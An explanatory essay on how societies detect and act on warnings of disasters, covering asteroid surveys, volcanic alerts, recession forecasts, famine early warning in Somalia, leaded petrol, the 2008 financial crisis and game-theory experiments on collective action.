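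The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete. A 2005 law directed NASA to find, by the end of 2020, 90% of those at least 140 m across, which could devastate a region. NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. By August 2025 it had found 11,373, or 45%, and estimated that about 14,000 remained. The percentage varies because the total is an estimate. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put it at about 40% in February 2026. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) reports that only about 10% of objects between 45 m and 140 m have been found.

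The search isn't speeding up either. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, but discoveries in 2026 were running a few hundred behind the previous year. Ground-based telescopes have trouble searching near the Sun. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, partly to cover that region, and expects to launch it no earlier than September 2027.

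Undiscovered asteroids still pose a small but not negligible risk. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) simulated five million near-Earth objects, three of which hit the Earth, and estimated each object's chance of impact at 4 × 10⁻⁹ per year. For 14,000 undiscovered asteroids, the chance of an impact is therefore 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about 1 in 180 per century. This estimate is rough because it is based on three simulated impacts, and some other researchers' impact rates are less than half as high.

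### The alert over 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile spotted an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It is about 60 m across, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's page *2024 YR4*. The network notifies governments and space agencies when the chance of an impact passes 1%, and did so on 29 January 2025.

The estimate then rose to 2.3%, and on 18 February to 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.28% after another night of observations. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives a final figure of 0.004%, and the network closed the alert on 24 February.

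The asteroid had not changed course. Suppose that its possible positions on the day form a line 1,000,000 km long, and that the Earth covers 13,000 km of it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1.3%. Further observations might shorten the line to 400,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.3%. Once the line is too short to reach the Earth, the chance falls to almost zero. (The true positions were not equally likely, but the effect is the same.)

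The estimated chance of impact therefore tends to rise before it drops sharply, even when the asteroid is going to miss. If astronomers issue 100 alerts at 3.1% and their estimates are sound, about 97 of the alerts should end in a miss, as this one did. The alert was a false alarm in that no impact was coming, but the forecast was not mistaken, because it gave a 96.9% chance of a miss.

The timing was fortunate because the asteroid was going to become too faint to observe after April 2025 and would not be visible again until about June 2028. If astronomers had still been unsure in April, they might have had to wait three years, leaving only four and a half years before the possible impact. The James Webb Space Telescope can shorten such waits. The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon had risen to 4.3%, but NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact after Webb observed the asteroid in February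 2026. Smaller asteroids fade even sooner. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) describes a test with an imaginary 10 m asteroid on the same path. Webb, unlike telescopes on the ground, could have ruled out an Earth impact before the asteroid disappeared from view.

### How much warning a deflection needs

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft, DART, into Dimorphos, a 151 m asteroid that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbital period of about 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes. *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026) reports that the asteroid's speed changed by around 2.7 millimetres per second. ESA's spacecraft Hera reached Dimorphos in November 2026 and photographed a crater spanning the asteroid's whole width.

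A change in speed of 2.7 mm/s adds up to only 85 km in a year, while the Earth's radius is about 6,400 km. An asteroid that loses speed also drops into a slightly smaller orbit and completes it sooner, which roughly triples the drift. At that rate, a push like DART's would take about 25 years to move an asteroid the size of Dimorphos by one Earth radius. A 60 m asteroid of the same density has about a sixteenth of the mass, so the same push would move it that far in less than two years. These rough figures leave out the time needed to build the spacecraft and fly it to the target.

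Early detection gives governments time to prepare a remedy, but they can still fail to use it. If astronomers had confirmed in 2028 that the asteroid 2024 YR4 was on course to hit Earth, engineers would have had two to three years to build a spacecraft and reach it. That might have been possible, but nobody keeps such a spacecraft ready. According to The Washington Times, space officials say humanity currently has no way to deflect asteroids large enough to destroy a city.

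### Volcanoes

Volcanologists also look for signs of rising magma, which can cause small earthquakes, swell the ground and release gas. Observatories summarise these signs as an alert level, usually on a scale of four or five colours or numbers, which officials use when deciding whether to evacuate.

*An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared observatories' alerts with the dates of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. The study looked at the 30 days before each eruption and counted a success if the observatory had raised the alert and not lowered it before the eruption began.

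Only 19% of the eruptions passed this test. In 10 cases the alert had reached a suitably high level, and in 28 it had risen but not far enough. Observatories raised the alert too late in 76 cases and never raised it in 75. In the other five they raised it and then lowered it too soon.

Most of these eruptions were small, and some small explosions of steam and ash give almost no sign beforehand. Observatories gave appropriate alerts for about 30% of larger eruptions. Equipment made a bigger difference than eruption size. Observatories with one or two seismometers near the volcano gave appropriate alerts for 14% of eruptions, compared with 43% for those with three or four seismometers plus instruments to measure gas and ground movement. Countries can therefore buy better detection, though well-equipped observatories probably also have more staff.

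Winson and colleagues give a more favourable figure of 55% when they also count alerts at volcanoes that were restless but did not erupt. Their percentages imply about 59 such alerts. The 55% is a share of alerts, whereas the 19% is a share of eruptions, so the 55% leaves out the 75 eruptions for which nobody raised an alert. Including them gives 97 successes in 253 cases, or 38%.

Nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate from these records, because observatories did not list the times when a volcano was restless and they left the alert level unchanged. But about 58% of the alerts they raised in advance were not followed by an eruption within a month. Winson and colleagues consider these alerts appropriate because the unrest was real, though people who left their homes when no eruption followed may disagree.

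In some of the misses, volcanologists saw the activity and chose not to raise the alert. At Sinabung in 2013, Indonesian volcanologists held back the highest alert while ash was rising 7–10 km, because the people on the ground were in little danger. Winson and colleagues also suspect that observatories hesitate for fear of alarming the public or driving tourists away. They recommend raising alerts more freely, since late and missing alerts far outnumbered premature ones.

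### Recessions

Economists have even more data than volcanologists, but their early warnings are worse. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defined a recession as a year in which a country's output fell, and found 153 of them among 1,306 country-years. It counted a recession as forecast if private forecasters' average prediction was a fall in output. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

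| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | Hit rate | False alarms (of 1,153) | False-alarm rate | Share of warnings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 3% | 8 | 0.7% | 62% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 9% | 18 | 1.6% | 56% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 55% | 27 | 2.3% | 24% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 77% | 33 | 2.9% | 22% |

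The forecasts behind the 77% hit rate come too late to be of much use. Interest-rate cuts and public spending take months to affect the economy, so a government that wants to prevent a recession needs the warning in the year before, when economists missed more than nine out of ten recessions.

The test is somewhat harsh, because an economist who sees a 30% chance of a recession may still forecast modest growth, and averaging the forecasts hides any individual who predicted a fall. Forecasters did notice that something was wrong. Between April and October of the year before each recession, they lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but not by enough.

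An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack good data and models, or may fear that a false alarm would harm them more than a correct warning would help them. They lean towards lack of information as the explanation, because forecasters also miss strong booms, and predicting a boom is less obviously risky for their reputations.

In April of the year before each of the 153 recessions, the International Monetary Fund failed to forecast 147 of them, and private forecasters missed 148. Governments that consulted both would have had hardly any more protection than those that consulted only one. This is an example of the problem of shared steps.

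### Dangers without precedent

Nobody can calculate what share of unprecedented dangers people detect in advance, because there is no list of such dangers and historians mostly know the ones that somebody foresaw. The cases below show that specialists can sometimes recognise such a danger from theory alone.

The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before the discovery of fission. His amendments that summer described the critical mass and the potential for explosives. He wanted to keep the patent secret from hostile powers, so he offered it to the British military. The War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936, after he wrote that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, which draws on a 2015 case study by Katja Grace,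 reports that other scientists took little interest for at least five years, partly because the physics seemed speculative.

After the discovery of fission in late 1938, Szilárd and several colleagues urged physicists not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. A French team published anyway in 1939, but by 1940 Szilárd's group had persuaded many leading scientists and journal editors to keep such findings secret. Enrico Fermi withheld a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for a reactor. German physicists had concluded that it was not, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Secrecy may have slowed them, but Germany also spent far less on the work than the United States did, so the effect of secrecy is hard to judge.

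Szilárd foresaw the atomic bomb eleven years before anyone used it but did not prevent it. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that Germany might make atomic bombs, and they helped create a new danger by suggesting that the United States pursue them too.

The American bomb project raised a different fear, that a nuclear explosion might set off an unstoppable reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. With no precursor to observe, the physicist Emil Konopinski and his colleagues had to rely on calculation. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen in the air to sustain such a reaction. But they acknowledged a "distant probability" that the process was more complicated than their analysis allowed, and recommended further work.

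*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines a statement attributed to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The project's analysis contains no such figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had invented it and that it was far too high. If Compton meant what he reportedly said, he was willing to accept an expected loss of about 7,000 lives in a world of about 2.3 billion people, before counting future generations.

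Physicists established before the first test that the fear was a false alarm. But the people who checked the danger were also building the bomb, and nobody had agreed beforehand how small the risk had to be. Kent found a similar weakness in the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which some people feared might create a hypothetical particle able to convert the whole Earth into a different form of matter. In the first version of their paper, one group of physicists wrote that upper limits on the risk, which ran as high as about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent objected. Strong theoretical arguments suggested that the true risk was far below these limits, but being able to calculate a risk does not qualify someone to decide whether it is acceptable. Kent recommends setting limits on acceptable risk well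 in advance and involving experts with no stake in the experiment.

In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked their colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

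No epidemic followed, but that is weak evidence that the meeting prevented one. Later research suggested that most of these experiments were never very dangerous, so the episode was probably closer to a false alarm than an averted catastrophe. The precautions were still reasonable, since they delayed the work only briefly and regulators could loosen them as they learned more.

Critics of Asilomar mainly point out that most of the participants wanted to do the research themselves, and that the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. The meeting was therefore a poor test of whether scientists would give up something they valued. The people who saw the danger were also the ones doing the experiments, so they could stop without first convincing a government, an advantage Szilárd lacked in 1934.

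## Acting on a warning

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, most people who detect a danger have to persuade somebody else to pay for a response, and that person may believe the warning and still do nothing.

### When a warning justifies action

Under the *cost-loss rule*, acting on a warning is worthwhile if *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* is the loss that action would prevent, and *C* is the cost of acting. This is the same as *p* > *C*/*L*. If flood barriers cost $1 million to put up and would prevent $20 million of damage in a flood, a town should use them whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%.

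A town that follows this rule will often put up barriers for floods that never come. If each warning means a 6% chance of a flood, about 94 out of 100 will be false alarms, but the town will still save money by acting on all of them. If the barriers prevented damage worth a thousand times their cost, the town should act even on warnings that were wrong 99.8% of the time. The flood forecaster described earlier gave 9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so acting on them all is worthwhile if the response prevents damage worth more than about six and a half times its cost.

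Rob Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012), a report for the British think tank Chatham House, cites estimates for droughts in Kenya and Ethiopia. Early action there includes buying food in advance, treating and feeding livestock, and buying herders' animals before the animals weaken. The last two columns below apply the cost-loss rule to the report's figures.

| Region | Early action | Emergency response | Break-even probability | False alarms per real crisis at break-even |
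|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wajir, Kenya | $85 million | $257 million | 33% | 2.0 |
| Southern Ethiopia | $209 million | $1,614 million | 13% | 6.7 |

Bailey calculates that donors could fund early action by mistake three times in Wajir, or eight times in southern Ethiopia, before spending as much as one emergency response costs. To break even, they can make about one mistake fewer, because they also have to pay for the early action that proves necessary. The estimates leave out the value of the lives saved, and including it would justify acting on weaker warnings. But they also assume that early action makes the emergency response unnecessary. If early action saved only half the cost of the emergency response in Wajir, the break-even probability would double to 66%.

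Waiting can also be rational. Suppose Wajir has a 50% chance of a crisis, and in a month everybody will know whether the rains have failed. If acting then would cost $120 million and work equally well, waiting would cost $60 million on average, compared with $85 million for acting now. Waiting becomes a mistake if the delay makes the remedy much less effective, as it does when herders lose their animals in the meantime. Bailey recommends starting with cheap measures that are useful even if no crisis follows, and agreeing beforehand which events will trigger more funding.

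### When somebody else bears the loss

The rule leads to the wrong decision for society if the person who decides doesn't bear the loss. Drawing on interviews with 30 people from donors, aid agencies and early-warning services, Bailey found that officials feared funding a response to a crisis that did not happen, because critics could trace the waste to them. Responding late was less risky for officials, because the victims lived abroad and could not hold them to account, and no single donor was responsible for preventing the crisis. Preventing a crisis also brought officials little credit, as one would expect from the preparedness paradox.

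Imagine that an official suffers 10 units of blame for an unnecessary response and 2 units for a late one. Acting is in the official's interest if 2*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which requires a probability above 83%. In Wajir, early action is worthwhile above 33%. This official would ignore every warning between the two figures, without being ignorant or irrational. (The units are invented, but Bailey's interviews suggest that the imbalance is real.)

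Aid agencies had a similar problem. At one agency, local staff were slow to raise the alarm before the 2011 crisis in the Horn of Africa because they thought a response would push them over budget. They did not know that the agency had funding arrangements to prevent this. At other agencies, staff emailed a warning to headquarters and considered their duty done, though perhaps nobody there was clearly responsible for deciding what to do.

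### Somalia in 2011, 2017 and 2022

Somalia's 2011 famine came after ample warning. Between August 2010 and July 2011, two monitoring services issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors. One of them, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government created in 1985, warned in February 2011 that poor rains from April to June could cause a severe crisis. A donor told Bailey that this warning was "not useful to unlock resources", because donors responded to figures for deaths and malnutrition, which rise only once people are starving.

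The United Nations declared a famine on 20 July. Donors had given $309 million by then, and they gave another $316 million over the next month. The Independent's *Somalia* reports that about 30,000 people a month were already dying when the declaration came. The first scientific survey of the death toll estimated that 258,000 people had died, half of them young children.

Explanations of the delay differ. According to Scoop's *Failure To Respond To Early Signs Of Famine Cost Lives*, Oxfam and Save the Children blamed a culture of risk aversion for a six-month delay in large-scale aid. Bailey gives more weight to politics. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the famine areas, and under American law aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached the group. Funding for the region fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States gave less. ENN's *The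 2011 famine in Somalia*, published by a network of nutrition specialists, also lists the American laws among the causes.

The laws cannot be the whole explanation, because donors were also late in Kenya and Ethiopia during the same drought. Money alone would not have solved the problem in Somalia either, because al-Shabaab had banned the World Food Programme (WFP) and most of the large foreign charities. But Ethiopia's history supports Bailey's emphasis on politics. Donors responded slowly to its food crisis in 2000, during its border war with Eritrea, and much faster in 2003, when it had become an American partner against terrorism.

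Drought threatened Somalia with famine again in 2017 and 2022, and both times the country avoided a declaration.

| | 2011 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | From August 2010 | From January 2017 | From late 2020, as successive rains failed |
| Large-scale funding | After the declaration in July 2011 | Within a few months of the warning | Mostly from mid-2022 |
| Famine declared | Yes | No | No |
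| Estimated excess deaths | 258,000 | About 45,000 in 2017–18 | About 43,000 |

Excess deaths are those above the number expected in normal times. The two later estimates, from studies led by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, show how much harm can happen without a famine. The official definition of famine requires, among other things, at least two deaths per 10,000 people each day. In an area with a million people, that is about 6,000 deaths a month, so thousands can die every month below the threshold.

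This helps explain why aid organisations disagree about 2022. In WFP's *Somalia*, the agency's country director credits "timely and generous funding" with averting famine. Oxfam and Save the Children's *Dangerous Delay 2*, published that year, calls the response too late and too small. In April 2022, agencies had received less than 5% of the money they had requested for the year. Donors acted in time to prevent a declared famine, but much of the damage to people's health and herds had already occurred.

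The most obvious difference between 2011 and 2017 is that donors gave money earlier in 2017. Donors also remembered 2011, and agencies could reach more people because al-Shabaab had lost several important towns. Aid workers made more use of cash payments, which are harder to intercept than lorries of food. Three droughts are too few to separate these effects, especially as the droughts themselves differed. The lower death tolls still suggest that donors could have saved many of those who died in 2011.

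### Famine warning since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump froze most American foreign aid. Context's *Global hunger monitor faces 'large gap' after US aid cuts* reports that the company running FEWS NET received a stop-work order on 27 January and that the website went offline two days later. In Lauren Kent's *A US-run system alerts the world to famines* (CNN, 2025), food security specialist Daniel Maxwell said that the freeze on food aid was doing more immediate harm than the loss of information.

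The service returned that summer. In Gabrielle Emanuel's *U.S. famine warning system comes back, but questions loom* (2025), the famine scholar Alex de Waal welcomed its return but doubted that donors would act on its findings after such large cuts.

A year later, as Somalia's food crisis worsened, FEWS NET stopped publishing updates on the country. It also left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its regular outlook in August 2026. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former American aid official, said in NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) that the administration did not want its own system to document the damage from its cuts. The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities, and promised to resume reporting on all three in September. If Konyndyk is right, the decision-makers were avoiding a warning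 that would have increased the blame for inaction. His evidence is circumstantial, but they could plausibly have had that incentive.

Other organisations were still issuing warnings, so the shortage of aid was not due to a lack of information. Xinhua's *WFP warns funding shortfall fueling Somalia's nutrition crisis* (2026) reports that in June two million Somalis faced emergency-level hunger and about three quarters of them received no food aid. WFP had fed more than four million people a month a few years earlier, but by September it could support about 670,000.

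Somalia avoided a declared famine that autumn partly through luck. Axadle's *Somalia hunger, malnutrition crises persist* (2026) reports that Burhakaba district, at risk of famine in April, had improved after rain and an expansion of aid. By then a new risk had emerged among displaced people in Baidoa, where analysts expected severe floods. The IPC, the body that classifies food crises, withdrew that warning in November because the floods had not happened (*SOMALIA*, 2026). It still expected 5.3 million people to face crisis levels of hunger or worse. A donor who had ignored the Baidoa warning would have escaped blame, although the risk had passed because of the weather.

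### What voters reward

Elected politicians face a similar imbalance at home. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. Their statistical model controlled for lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections.

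Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, which works out to about $27,000 per extra vote. The gain came entirely from payments to individuals. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, had no measurable effect on the vote.

Preparedness spending had no significant effect on votes, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large one. The standard error that Healy and Malhotra report implies that the same increase in preparedness spending would have gained the party at most about 0.1 points. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

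They estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 over its lifetime. The $15 estimate is much less certain than the voting result. Its statistical margin of error runs from roughly $3 to $27, and that range leaves out uncertainty about the assumed interest rate and how fast defences wear out. Even a $3 return would make preparedness a good investment. These figures are averages for past projects, however, and the next project may be less valuable if governments have already built the best ones.

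Whether voters are short-sighted is less clear. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would prioritize prevention over relief, while 20% preferred relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrust government also put prevention first. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures, which suggests that this support isn't limited to surveys.

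Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news. They also cite evidence that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents care about prevention. Voters may therefore want prevention without rewarding the politicians who provide it. If so, publicising preparedness would do more good than trying to change public attitudes. But politicians will have the same reason to neglect preparedness until they expect voters to reward it.

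### The 2008 financial crisis

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, chaired by Brooksley Born, published a list of questions about whether the United States needed stricter rules for privately traded derivatives, but it proposed no new rules. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower will default. Banks traded these contracts directly with each other, so regulators could not see who owed what to whom.

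The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly opposed Born the same day. They argued that even raising the question could cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. In September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a private rescue. Congress nevertheless barred Born's commission from making new rules for six months. She left office in 1999, and in December 2000 Congress passed a law exempting most of these contracts from regulation.

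Her warning was right about an important weakness. The insurance group AIG had sold protection against defaults on mortgage-related securities without holding enough money to pay, and it needed a government rescue in September 2008. State regulators supervised its insurance companies and a federal savings-bank regulator oversaw the parent company, but none of them had effective control over the unit that sold the protection.

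*How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, a brief study of the crisis commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that senior officials were overconfident and neglected unlikely but severe outcomes. It draws mainly on a book by Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve. It adds that some risks were outside every agency's remit, which may have encouraged each agency to think they were somebody else's job. Born's case was partly the reverse, because she thought derivatives were her job and more powerful officials told her they were not.

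Many people in finance also had little reason to prevent the crisis. Suppose that a trader receives 10% of any profit and bears none of any loss. A bet with a 95% chance of making $10 million and a 5% chance of losing $500 million loses the firm an average of $15.5 million but earns the trader an average of $950,000. A trader who had to share the loss would reject the bet under the cost-loss rule.

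Born did not predict the crisis as a whole, and stricter rules for derivatives might not have prevented it. Blinder also blames inflated house prices, heavy borrowing, reckless mortgage lending and unreliable credit ratings. Regulation could have made the losses smaller or easier to contain, but many mortgage lenders would probably still have failed.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and some public health specialists objected before sales began in 1923. The next year five workers died after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey.

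The US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that nobody would notice until the fuel was in use everywhere. The industry argued that the fuel was essential and that nobody had shown that it harmed the public. A government committee then spent about seven months studying garage workers and drivers. In 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and recommended further research.

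For the next four decades the industry paid for most of that research, which governments used to judge its product. The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that the body naturally contains some lead and can tolerate it below a certain level. He insisted that critics prove harm before regulators acted, while his own laboratory produced most of the available data.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist who measured lead in rocks to calculate the age of the Earth, challenged this in 1965. He argued that people carried about a hundred times as much lead as was natural. Kehoe had compared exposed people with others who were also contaminated, which made high levels look normal.

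The American phase-out began in the 1970s, partly because car makers needed catalytic converters, which lead destroys, to meet new limits on air pollution. This gave a powerful industry a reason to want unleaded petrol. Manufacturers of the additive challenged the first limits on lead in court and lost in 1976. Average levels of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, which is strong evidence that petrol had been a major source.

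The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, but companies continued to sell the lead additive abroad. In 2010 one of them, Innospec, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia, in part to keep the additive in use. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning.

Henderson had no measurements to prove his case in 1925, so the committee's doubts were understandable. But the committee was wrong to allow leaded gasoline because the harm was unproven. Even a modest chance of slowly poisoning the whole population could have justified the cost of other ways to prevent engine knock, such as adding alcohol, at least while independent scientists investigated.

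### What the failures have in common

In all three failures, most of the loss fell on people who did not make the decision, and responsibility was divided or unclear. Acting also conflicted with a powerful interest: counter-terrorism in Somalia, bank profits in 1998 and fuel sales in 1925. Those in charge asked for proof that could not exist until the harm occurred.

*Warnings* (2017), by former White House counter-terrorism official Richard Clarke and former diplomat R.P. Eddy, examines disasters that an expert had correctly foreseen, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis. From these cases, Clarke and Eddy drew criteria for spotting neglected warnings, which cover the warning itself, the decision-makers, the person who gives it and the critics. For example, a warning deserves more attention if it comes from a recognised expert with data,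 if nothing like the predicted disaster has happened before, if nobody clearly has the job of responding, and if the critics have a stake in being right.

Somalia and leaded petrol are better tests of these criteria than the financial crisis, because the book already covered the financial crisis. Both cases meet the criterion of divided responsibility. The criterion of critics with a stake fits leaded petrol very well but Somalia poorly, since hardly anybody disputed the forecasts there. Somalia had also suffered a famine in the early 1990s, so the danger was not new. The services monitoring Somalia had plenty of data, whereas Henderson had expertise but little evidence about exhaust fumes.

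Divided responsibility does not guarantee failure. Somalia had many donors in both 2011 and 2017, but they responded much faster in 2017. An explanation of the failures has to include something that changed between those years, such as better access or the memory of the earlier famine.

The larger problem is that Clarke and Eddy chose cases in which the expert was right, and mistaken experts may have the same characteristics. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 warnings are correct, and that 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the mistaken ones meet the criteria. That gives 45 correct warnings and 285 false alarms, so a warning that meets the criteria has only a 14% chance of being right. This is still nearly three times the original 5%, and by the cost-loss rule it would justify any response that costs less than about a seventh of the loss it would prevent.

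## Getting many governments to act together

Divided responsibility slowed the response in Somalia, even though a single rich donor could have paid for much of the aid. Global dangers are harder to address, because no authority can make one country responsible for them and often no country can deal with them alone. Several governments acting independently are less likely to fail than one, as long as each tries as hard as it would if no others could act.

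### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed a game in which *N* actors face the same danger and any one of them can stop it. Whoever acts bears a cost *c*, and everybody then gains a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. Each actor would therefore prefer somebody else to act, but if nobody does, nobody gains anything. They all decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will do.

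Suppose each actor stays idle with probability *q*. An actor who steps in gets *b* − *c*. An actor who waits gets *b* unless all the others wait too, so waiting is worth *b*(1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹) on average. In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, or everybody would switch to the better one. Setting the two values equal gives *q*ᴺ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is *q*ᴺ, which is *c*/*b* raised to the power *N*/(*N* − 1).

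If the cost is a quarter of the benefit, the results are:

| Number of actors | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

A lone actor would always act, because the benefit exceeds the cost. Adding a second actor creates a 6% chance that nobody acts, and adding more raises it towards 25%. If ten actors each remained as likely to act as members of a pair, that chance would be about one in a million. On average, the extra actors make nobody better off, since each still expects to gain *b* − *c*.

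Diekmann connected this result to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968 when studying why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. *Let George Do It* traces a similar idea to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of providing what all their members need.

Real people do not follow the formula closely. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), participants played the game once, in groups of between 3 and about 100. Their willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily as the groups grew, and a higher cost reduced it only in the smallest groups. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) offers a possible explanation. If some players dislike unknown odds, larger groups will include people who always volunteer, and success becomes certain.

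Small departures from the formula make a large difference. A rescue would be as likely with ten actors as with two if each of the ten acted 24% of the time, instead of the 14% the formula predicts. The dilemma therefore shows that extra actors can make a rescue less likely, but not that they usually do.

The result also depends on the actors being unable to talk. If they can agree on a volunteer, that actor has no reason to refuse, because the others will stay idle and acting alone is still worthwhile. Towns solve the problem this way when they pay a fire brigade. Unequal actors can solve it without an agreement. If only one country is large enough for its own benefit to exceed the cost, it will act because it can't expect any other country to. The search for dangerous asteroids is close to this case, since American taxpayers have paid for most of a survey that protects everyone.

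### Games about a shared catastrophe

For many dangers, one volunteer is not enough. Researchers have studied these dangers with games in which group members lose their money unless they jointly pay enough to prevent a disaster.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) divided 180 students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the group's total reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they faced a 90%, 50% or 10% risk of losing it all. The last two columns below show what a player could expect to keep.

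| Risk of loss | Groups that reached the target (of 10) | If everybody pays €20 | If nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 | €20 | €36 |

The groups that faced a 10% risk were right not to pay, because prevention would have cost more than it was worth. At 50%, paying and not paying were equally good on average. The failures at 90% are troubling because half of the groups missed the target, most of them narrowly, even though everybody would have been five times better off if the group had paid.

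Larger groups did worse in a similar game, even though each player's fair share stayed the same. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) recruited 351 students in China and set the risk of loss at 50%. Some groups could not communicate, while players in others could answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, which showed the group how they felt about its progress and prospects.

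| Players in the group | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | About 10% | About 20% |

Only eight groups of eleven played under each condition, so the difference between 10% and 20% is about one group. The overall pattern is more reliable, because Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, once with players from 33 countries, and found nearly the same success rates. Communication worked mainly by keeping cooperative players from giving up when the group fell behind, and it had no effect on the committed free riders.

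### Uncertainty about how much is enough

Players in these games knew the target. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know it. They assigned 400 German students to 40 groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few, a catastrophe cost every player about €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

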